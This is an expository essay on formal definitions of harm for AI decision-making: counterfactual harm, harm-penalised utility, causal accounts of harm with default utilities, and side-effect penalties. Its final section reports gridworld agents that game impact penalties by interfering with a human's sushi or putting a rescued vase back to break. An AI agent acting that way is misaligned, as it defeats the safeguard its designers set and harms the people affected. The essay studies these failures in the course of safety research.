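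The default can be an action rather than doing nothing. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. Most people would say that she failed to benefit him but didn't harm him, which is the result if the default is "no gift". If the default is giving him the clubs, she harmed him. That default is the natural one if Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, so in that case keeping the clubs harms him.

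Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They treat the default as part of the question, just as a drug trial has to specify what the control group receives. That is reasonable, but it means people can't use the formula to settle a dispute about what Alice owed Bob. They have to settle that first and then enter the answer as the default.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

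Half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% recover. Richens and colleagues claim doctors would still favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

Their model of this case has three independent background conditions. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover if untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The patients who die under treatment 1 are resistant and not robust, so they would have died anyway. The patients who die under treatment 2 are the allergic ones, half of whom are robust. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment, the results are:

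| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, and it would accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

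Treatment 1 is harmless only when compared with no treatment. Compared with each other, the two treatments each have an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients would die under the first and survive under the second, and another 16% would survive under the first and die under the second. The default also matters when nobody treats the patient and she dies. If clinical guidelines required her doctor to give treatment 1, the harm of not treating her is 0.6, the chance that it would have saved her. If the person who didn't treat her was a bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is not treating her, and the harm is 0.

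### What a trial leaves open

The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely as others to be robust. If only robust patients are allergic, and 40% of them are, 20% of all patients still die under treatment 2, but all those who die would have lived without it, so the harm is 0.2. If only patients who aren't robust are allergic, everyone who dies would have died anyway, so the harm is 0.

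All three versions have a recovery rate of 50% without treatment and 80% with it. In general, the share of patients who die under a treatment but would have recovered without it lies between

max{0, r₀ − r} and min{r₀, 1 − r},

where r₀ is the recovery rate without the treatment and r the rate with it. For 50% and 80%, these limits are 0 and 0.2. A trial of any size leaves the whole range open, so counterfactual harm does not reduce to interventional quantities. The two treatments differ in harm only because of what we stipulated about the background conditions.

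More measurements can help us calculate the harm. Suppose a blood test identifies the robust patients, who are half of the population, before treatment. In a trial of treatment 2 on robust patients alone, everyone in the untreated group recovers and 20% of the treated group die, so the expected harm in this group is exactly 0.2. The other patients all die if untreated, so treatment can't harm them. The expected harm across the population is therefore 0.1, and we don't need any assumption about allergies. But doctors who had such a test would no longer give treatment 2 to robust patients, and recovery rates alone would justify this decision. When we can tell in advance whom an action will harm, maximising expected utility already avoids much of the harm.

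### Making an agent averse to harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise a harm-penalized utility,

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y),

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then prefers an action to the default only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. With any positive λ, it prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2.

The result is less attractive if only treatment 2 is available. Its benefit is four times its harm, so an agent with λ above 3 leaves everyone untreated, and 50 patients in every 100 die instead of 20. If we have only the trial data, the harm could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The agent might then stop treating people at a λ as low as 1.5, or it might treat them however high λ is.

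An example about an AI investment assistant shows that the penalty differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by any number K up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment as it is.

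An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant that maximises the mean return minus λ times its variance never makes the clever trade. The trade leaves the variance at its original level, so any λ large enough to rule out larger bets also makes a certain $80 preferable. Once λ exceeds about 0.0031, the assistant cancels the investment, because its objective treats market losses that Alice would have suffered anyway the same as losses that the assistant causes.

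A harm-averse assistant does make that distinction. The clever trade causes no harm, because Alice is $10 better off however the market moves. Multiplying the investment causes an expected harm of about $8.33 for each unit of K above 1. The assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9 and otherwise chooses K = 20.

So with λ = 10, an agent would refuse to give treatment 2 but would multiply Alice's bet by twenty. This is consistent, since the bet's benefit is thirteen times its harm and the treatment's benefit is only four times its harm, but few people would call such an assistant cautious. Harm aversion doesn't replace risk aversion, and Alice might reasonably want both.

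### Why outcome data are not enough

We could try to avoid counterfactuals by penalizing the agent for deaths under treatment 2, perhaps with a penalty learned from feedback from patients and doctors. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it is the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the outcome, as standard machine learning objectives are. They argue that no factual objective reliably avoids harm once the environment changes.

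An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent that maximises it could still sometimes take such an action. Harm-penalised utility, which is expected utility minus λ times expected harm, is never a strictly harmful objective when λ is positive, because replacing a strictly harmful action with the better one always increases it.

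Two theorems about factual objectives assume that outcomes matter enough to the user that, for any two of the actions in question, the best outcome under either is better than the worst outcome under the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated violates this assumption.

- If the assumption holds for the default and one other action, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the user's own utility is strictly harmful.
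- If it holds for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some change after which maximising that objective is strictly harmful.

The second theorem is more surprising, because it covers objectives designed to avoid harm and agents that retrain after the change. Its proof relies on the fact that experimental results don't always determine counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues take two treatments with the same expected utility and construct two environments in which each action has the same distribution of outcomes. The first treatment is more harmful in one environment, and the second is more harmful in the other. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both environments, so if it favours either treatment, it favours the more harmful one in one of the environments. If the two treatments' scores are equal, an agent could choose either.

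The proof also restricts which actions the agent can choose. Without this restriction, an objective that rewards only the default action would be a counterexample to the theorem whenever the default is always available, because the objective is factual and the default never causes harm compared with itself. An agent with this objective would still be useless as a doctor, since it would never treat anyone.

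More seriously, the argument also applies to anyone trying to calculate the harm, because the two environments produce the same data, even in experiments. An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility chooses correctly in both only if somebody has given it the right causal model for each. Richens and colleagues assume that the model is known and suggest using upper bounds on harm when it isn't. But the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so an agent that relied on it would again be indifferent between them. The theorem shows that outcome data can't guarantee harm avoidance, but it doesn't show how to obtain the missing information.

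### Doses of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply their method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. It predicts the improvement in a patient's symptoms at a daily dose of a milligrams as

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ are random quantities and ε is noise. The default is a dose of zero. Without a penalty for harm, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, it is 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose than that reduces the expected harm by 90% compared with 19.3 mg, while reducing the average effect of the drug by only 2%.

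These percentages are of very different quantities, so comparing them directly is misleading. Under the model's parameters, 19.3 mg improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points on a standard scale and causes an expected harm of about 0.005 points. The lower dose therefore gives up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm. That is worthwhile only if a point of harm matters more than forty times as much as a point of average improvement.

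The tiny figure for harm also depends on the model's assumption that ε would have been the same if the patient had taken no drug, so that it cancels when we compare the two outcomes. Trials can't test this assumption. If some of that noise would have been different, the expected harm would be higher at every dose, but the trial results would look the same.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Nobody can observe what happens to the same patient both with and without a treatment. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argued in 2023 that doctors can make personalised decisions without counterfactuals. In their view, a decision should depend only on the probabilities of outcomes under each available action, and experiments can estimate those probabilities.

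Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise another objection that would apply even if we could observe the joint outcomes. They count a treatment as harmful to a patient if her outcome is worse than it would have been under the existing standard of care. Their invented example has three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that isn't yet active. The table lists the six possible outcomes from worst to best, the probability of each outcome under each option, and two ways of assigning utilities to the outcomes.

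| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Utility, first scale | Utility, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant TB | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Multidrug-resistant TB | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent TB | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Cured, with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Cured, without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 10 | 10 |

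Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest, so doctors adopt them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3, so doctors switch again. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, even though each change met the doctors' rule.

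The ranges reflect our ignorance of the joint outcomes, but the cycle would remain even if we knew them. For example, if the outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 7/12 of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 7/12, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 25/36.

One reply is that we should choose a single default and compare everything with that. This gives the following shares of patients harmed:

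| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by strong antibiotics | Harmed by weak antibiotics | Most favourable balance of benefit and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 | strong antibiotics |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | weak antibiotics |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | no treatment |

(In the first two rows, the named option ties with the default if the harm is exactly 1/2.) Each default produces a consistent ranking, but the recommendation is different in every row. The reply works only if we have a reason to keep one default permanently. Medicine usually compares new drugs with the current standard of care, which changes after each successful trial, so the cycle would return.

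A better reply is that the example measures harm only by the number of patients harmed, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. Sawant and Stensrud themselves identify this as the source of the problem. The formula of Richens and colleagues weights each harm by the loss of utility, which is enough to remove the cycle.

To see why, call the three options A, B and C. An agent with harm aversion λ accepts a move from A to B if it raises expected utility by at least λ times the expected harm. Suppose that it accepts the moves from A to B and from B to C. The total rise in expected utility is then at least λ times the two harms added together. For each patient, the loss in going directly from A to C can't be greater than her losses on the two separate steps, because a gain on either step can only reduce it:

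max{0, U_A − U_C} ≤ max{0, U_A − U_B} + max{0, U_B − U_C}.

The expected harm of the direct move is therefore no greater than the two harms combined, so the agent accepts that move too. Sawant and Stensrud's objection is sound against rules that count the people harmed, including rules that give extra weight to that number, but it doesn't refute the original formula.

### Expected utility as an alternative

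Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. On the first scale in the table, the expected utilities are about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. Each option has a single expected utility, so the comparisons can't form a cycle, and we can calculate these utilities from trials without any assumption about joint outcomes.

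The ranking still depends on the scale. On the second scale, the figures are about 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that we can get any order of the three by choosing suitable utilities, even if we never change which outcomes count as better. People may disagree about the utilities, but they can at least discuss how bad drug-resistant TB is compared with latent TB, whereas nobody can observe how many patients have each pair of outcomes.

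Another interventional measure is how far an action raises the log-odds of a harmful event chosen in advance, such as a death, compared with abstaining. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't occur.) In the earlier example, the log-odds of death are 0 without treatment and about −1.4 under treatment 1 or 2, so neither treatment is harmful by this measure. The measure is sensitive to increases in rare dangers. Raising the risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as raising it from 50% to 91%. This sensitivity may suit a safety rule for an AI system that should avoid unusual risks, but it makes the measure a poor guide to how many people will die.

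Both measures treat treatments 1 and 2 as equivalent. This seems right for choosing between them in advance, because a patient who doesn't know whether she is robust, resistant or allergic has an 80% chance of living under either. We might care that the doctor would cause some of the deaths under treatment 2, but if we care enough to withhold it when nothing else is available, more patients die.

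After a patient dies, her family may ask whether the treatment killed her or whether she would have died anyway. Neither the recovery rates nor an expected utility can answer that. In the model of Richens and colleagues, the probability that she would have lived without the treatment is 0 if she received treatment 1 and 0.5 if she received treatment 2. These probabilities answer the family's question, though they are only as good as the model.

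### An AI system's own estimate of harm

We might also want to know whether an AI system chose an action while expecting it to harm someone. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer about such expectations from the system's decisions and their results. They assume that some structural causal model describes how the system chooses, whatever happens inside it, and they define the system's beliefs as the probabilities in that model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where we observe the system.

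A grounded medical system predicts the correct recovery rates for treatments 1 and 2. But its model could contain any of the three versions of the allergy, so its estimate of the harm of treatment 2 could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Observing the system for longer wouldn't narrow this range.

The theorem that Bellot and colleagues state for this case appears to contain a slip. In the June 2025 version, the limits on harm are max{0, r + r₀ − 1} and min{r, r₀}, where r and r₀ are the recovery rates under the decision and the default. For rates of 80% and 50%, this puts harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but harm can't exceed 0.2 if only 20% of treated patients die. These formulas give the limits on the share of patients who would recover either way. The paper's definition of harm, and the step in the proof just before the limits, lead instead to a range from max{0, r₀ − r} to min{r₀, 1 − r}.

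Bellot and colleagues obtain a more pessimistic result for fairness. They call a decision counterfactually fair to someone if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex. If utility runs from 0 to 1, an observer can only narrow the system's estimate of the difference in expected utility to a range of width 1, which always includes zero. So we can never conclude from behaviour that the system expects its decisions to be unfair in this sense. Expected harm is easier to infer because it compares two decisions whose effects the system already predicts correctly, whereas grounding doesn't cover the effects of changing someone's sex.

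The corrected limits sometimes let us conclude that the system expects harm. If it chooses a decision with a 50% recovery rate over a default with an 80% rate, its model must imply a harm of at least 0.3, because at least 30% of patients would recover under the default but not under the decision. The lower limit is above zero exactly when the decision has a lower recovery rate than the default. When recovery and death are the only outcomes, this is Sawant and Stensrud's test for interventionist harm. A grounded system's behaviour can therefore only prove that it expects to harm people when an ordinary trial would already show that its decision is worse on average.

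## Harm as a bad outcome actually caused

On the comparative account, the agent that deleted the file didn't harm the file's owner, because the scheduled job would have deleted it anyway. The philosopher Ben Bradley described a more extreme case. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and on the comparative account it didn't harm him. Bradley thought the concept of harm was such a mess that we should replace it with other concepts. Besides preemption, he saw a very serious problem in distinguishing harming people from merely failing to benefit them.

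In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues reply that definitions of actual causation already handle preemption. They define harm as actually causing a bad outcome and use a separate standard for what counts as bad.

### Three conditions

The definition adds three things to a structural causal model: an outcome variable O, a utility u for each outcome, and a default utility d, below which an outcome counts as bad. Suppose that X = x and the outcome is o. Then X = x harms a person if, for some alternative x′, two conditions hold:

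- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than x′ caused the outcome o rather than some better outcome o′.

It *strictly* harms her if a third condition also holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have occurred under x′.

H2 uses "caused" in the sense of Halpern's modified definition, so we may hold actual facts fixed to reach o′, but in H3 we hold nothing fixed.

In the file example, let the owner's utility be 1 if she has the file and 0 if she doesn't, and let the default be 1. H1 holds because the loss puts her below the default. H2 holds because the agent's deletion is an actual cause of the loss under Halpern's definition. H3 holds because she would have been equally badly off if the agent had left the file alone. The agent therefore strictly harmed her. The job did not harm her, because it did not cause the loss.

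The definition also shares the weaknesses of the causal test. Under it, two simultaneous deletions harm the owner together, but neither does individually. Using one of Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions in H2 would avoid this.

H2 allows a comparison with any alternative in the model, not only with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. The spraying still counts as a harm, because he could also have left Batman alone. But some alternative must have a better outcome. A successful operation that gives a dying patient only temporary relief leaves her below the default of normal health, but it doesn't harm her if every other option would have been worse.

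### Golf clubs and tips

The default utility is meant to separate harm from failing to benefit, like the default action in the story of Alice's golf clubs. In Beckers and colleagues' version, Batman keeps the clubs instead of giving them to Robin. H2 holds, so whether Batman harmed Robin depends on H1. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, Batman did not harm him, because the default is the utility of not having them. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default is plausibly the utility of having them, in which case Batman did harm him.

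The equation and the utilities stay the same if we replace the clubs with a tip for a waiter. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

Only the default can explain these different verdicts. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing it, and they consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets people see exactly what they disagree about. But as with a default action, we first have to decide what the waiter was due.

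### The car and the safety fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it within eight seconds. The manufacturer's standard gives a driver ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the software doesn't alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a mild injury. If the car had done nothing, his injury would have been severe.

Let C mean that there is a stationary car ahead, F that the software steers towards the fence, FH that the car hits the fence and CH that it hits the stationary car. The equations are

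F = C, FH = F, CH = C and not FH.

Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if it hits neither. The default utility is 1.

| We set | We hold fixed | FH | CH | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (what happened) | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F = 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F = 0 | CH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 holds because, as the last row shows, Bob escapes injury if the car doesn't steer into the fence and we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, so steering into the fence caused a mild injury rather than none. H3 fails because 0.5 is greater than the 0 in the second row. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

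The last row describes something that could not have happened, because a car that doesn't turn hits whatever is in front of it. In the file example, the same kind of supposition identified the process that destroyed the file, but here it implies that the car harmed Bob by taking the better of its two options. The manufacturer can admit this and say that the harm was justified. Whenever an action harms someone without strictly harming her, the alternative would have strictly harmed her.

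Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again, unhurt. We represent alerting him as a third value of F, 2. If he is right, setting F to 2 gives him a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed. Compared with that option, steering into the fence satisfies H1, H2 and H3, so the car strictly harmed him.

The definition does not settle this dispute. Part of the dispute is factual, since Bob may be wrong about his driving. The rest is about whether the model should include an option that the manufacturer left out of the software. It surely should if the manufacturer could have provided that option. Otherwise a company could avoid ever strictly harming its customers by giving its cars only bad options.

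### The dispute with Richens and colleagues

Richens and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an action rather than a utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that clinical guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, we compare the doctor's action with itself, so the harm is 0. A default utility avoids this problem because the drug causes the patient to end up below it.

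Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be the action the doctor ought to take. To judge whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment, and the harm is then positive. This gives the right result, but only because we chose the default to fit the question.

They can also get the usual verdict on the file with a second version of their formula, which follows only some of the causal paths. We suppose that the agent left the file alone but that the job behaved as it actually did. The file then survives, so the harm is 1 instead of 0. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to choose the paths, so a modeller can pick the ones that give the result they want.

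Two cases show why Richens and colleagues want this freedom. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no other way to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second, yet the two cases have the same equations. Richens and colleagues therefore ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second.

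The rival definition implies that in both cases Alice harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so we still have to decide which kind of harm matters in each case. The relevant difference between the cases is probably Alice's reason for acting, which neither model includes.

The more serious objections are that the definition counts some acts as harm when they aren't. In one example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's decision therefore caused the death, and the definition implies that he harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved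 him. H3 doesn't rule this case out, because it is satisfied when both outcomes are equally bad.

This is hard to fix by changing the causal test. If we ignore the risk of drowning, the sharpshooter example has the same equations as the file example when there is always a job. Staying on the bank corresponds to the agent's command, the second sharpshooter's shot to the agent's removal of the file, and the first sharpshooter to the job. A definition that depends only on the equations and values can't count the agent as harming the owner without also counting the officer as harming the soldier.

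In another example, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and keeps them. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. Since Eve clearly harmed Bob, his default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, because he would have been above that default if she had given him the clubs. A default utility specifies how well off Bob should be, but not who owes it to him. With default actions, we can say that Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob people.

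A default utility can also make us miss a harm that somebody else repairs. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money using his credit card, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount, so he ends with $1. If the default is $1, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. Richens and colleagues point out that we could count it as harm only by adding the amount stolen to the default, which Bob had no reason to expect. It is better to use a separate outcome for each time, because Bob was below the default until Eve helped him.

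Finally, Richens and colleagues object that the definition is intractable, because it includes Halpern's causal test. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have few variables with few values, so we can check every possibility. This is plausible for an inquiry into one accident, but less so for an AI system that has to estimate harm before each decision. Even the model of aripiprazole doses has infinitely many possible actions and outcomes.

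### From whether to how much

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the harm relative to a particular contrast as

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

and take the largest value over all the contrasts in H2. The minimum limits the harm to what the person was due and what she could have had. Suppose a customer owes the usual $20 tip on a $100 bill but has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5, she doesn't harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm corresponds to $4, not $19.

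This changes the comparison between treatments 1 and 2, which both have a recovery rate of 80%. With recovery as the default, and the same independent background conditions as before, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms only the 16% who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2. By the same method, leaving everyone untreated harms 46%, since half would die and 92% of those would have survived under at least one treatment. If treatment 1 were unavailable, an agent minimising this kind of harm would therefore give treatment 2, whereas a sufficiently harm-averse agent using the formula of Richens and colleagues would leave everyone untreated.

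Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine, a drug is usually described as less effective, rather than harmful, when another drug would have worked better for some patients. The reason for preferring treatment 1 is also odd. The difference between 20% and 16% is entirely patients who would die under either treatment or with none. They die from the treatment under treatment 2 and from the disease under treatment 1. A patient choosing for herself has little reason to care which of these causes her death.

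The quantified definition leaves out H3, which Beckers and colleagues say rarely matters, but it matters when the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. Steering into the fence then causes a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing also causes a harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the best Bob could have had is a mild injury. A car that minimised this quantity would rank injuring Bob mildly and injuring him severely equally. If the mild injury had a utility of 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the car would choose the severe injury. Counting only strict harm avoids this, because steering into the fence then causes no harm. An engineer using the measure to choose actions should therefore keep H3.

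A rule that chooses the action with the least expected harm can also give different recommendations depending on the default. Suppose that medication keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 99% chance of curing her and a 1% chance of killing her. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.495 for medication and 0.005 for surgery, so the rule recommends surgery. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.01, which lead to the same recommendation.) If she has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm, so the rule recommends it. It would do so even if the risk of death from surgery were one in a million, because the rule gives no weight to being better off than the default.

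Beckers and colleagues also consider changing the weight of small probabilities. In their example, a car driving at the speed limit has a fatal accident on one trip in a million, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. People still prefer the faster car, which fits the hypothesis that they treat such risks as zero. But this doesn't show that a manufacturer should treat them as zero, because over a billion trips the slower speed would prevent about 500 fatal accidents.

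### Harm in a safety specification

A definition of harm could also help specify what an AI system must not do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which cites both papers on harm by Beckers and colleagues, proposes systems with three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. In a follow-up, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), harm is just a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the verifier checks whether an upper bound on its probability is acceptably low. One way to define this variable is to list the harmful states of the world.

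That is much simpler than H1 to H3, but it leaves out who caused the state. Suppose the specification defines harm as the loss of the file by five past twelve. If the verifier takes the job into account, it computes a probability of harm of 1 whether or not the agent deletes the file, so it has to reject both options. Under a specification based on H2, it would reject only the deletion. The simpler approach may still be better for catastrophes, because we want the system to avoid states in which everyone is dead, whatever causes them.

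### How much of the verdict is causal

In the file example, the job fails the causal test, so it did not harm the owner, however high we set the default. The agent's deletion did cause the loss, but whether it harmed her depends on the default, and so on whether she was entitled to the file. If she had agreed that the server would keep the file only until noon, a reasonable default would be not having it, and the deletion would not have harmed her.

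Choosing a default can involve a substantial moral judgement. In *Quantifying Harm*, a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues take as the default that everyone stays in their current state of health, and conclude that sparing Billy harms nobody. But without the organs the five die, which is worse than their current state, and Billy's organs would have saved them. By H1 and H2, sparing him therefore harms all five. To get the intended result, we have to set each patient's default to dying without a transplant. That amounts to assuming that she has no claim on Billy's organs, which is the moral judgement the example was supposed to support.

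We could try to choose the default without a norm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline, which suggests comparing people with how well off they were before. This works for the file, which its owner had until noon, and for Bob, whom the car injured. But it can't explain why leaving no tip harms a waiter in one country and not in another, since it doesn't make him worse off than he was before in either country.

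Another approach is to state the norms separately from the causal test. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of several AI agents, takes the sequence of duty, breach, causation and harm from legal theory, and ties the omissions in its causal model to duties. In the golf clubs example, this approach would clear Alice without asking what she caused, because she had no duty to give the clubs away. It would not clear the officer this way, because he had a duty to help the soldier if he could. To clear him, we would have to say either that he had no duty to attempt a rescue that was bound to fail, or that his failure to attempt it made no difference.

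## Side effects of an AI system measured against a baseline

To apply these definitions of harm, we need to know whom an action affects and how much they value the results. An engineer training an AI agent often knows neither. She gives the agent the same reward for finishing a task whether or not it breaks a vase on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus.

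An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, which doesn't require anybody to list the bad changes in advance. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state we compare it with. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but an agent crossing a room saves only a little time by breaking a vase in its path. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette.

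*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers who study side effects use the baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, not to evaluate its performance. The baseline therefore differs from the default utility in the causal account of harm, where an outcome counts as bad if its utility falls below the default.

### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

There are three common baselines:

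- **Starting state:** the state of the world when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with its earlier actions unchanged.

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. Under the starting-state baseline, however, the agent receives a penalty once the human has eaten, because the sushi is permanently gone. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called interference.

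In the other gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every later step while the vase is intact. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

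With one of the measures of deviation described below, discounted relative reachability, the trained agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction | lets the human eat | puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | lets the human eat | keeps the vase safe |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). The agents in the table's two failure cases scored 0, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues designed these worlds to provoke the failures, so the scores show that the incentives exist but don't measure how often they would matter elsewhere.

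The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. At that later step, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so comparing the actual state with the baseline state misses the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. We make one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

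### Relative reachability and attainable utility

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But if return is impossible, the penalty is already at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability solves this by considering every state, not just the baseline. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, lower the more steps it needs to get there from x, and 0 if it can't get there at all. If S is the set of all states, the deviation is

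d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max{R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0},

where the sum runs over every state s in S. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Suppose a room contains two vases, each of which is intact or broken, and ignore how long it takes to move between the four possible states. From the state with both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so it is 0.75.

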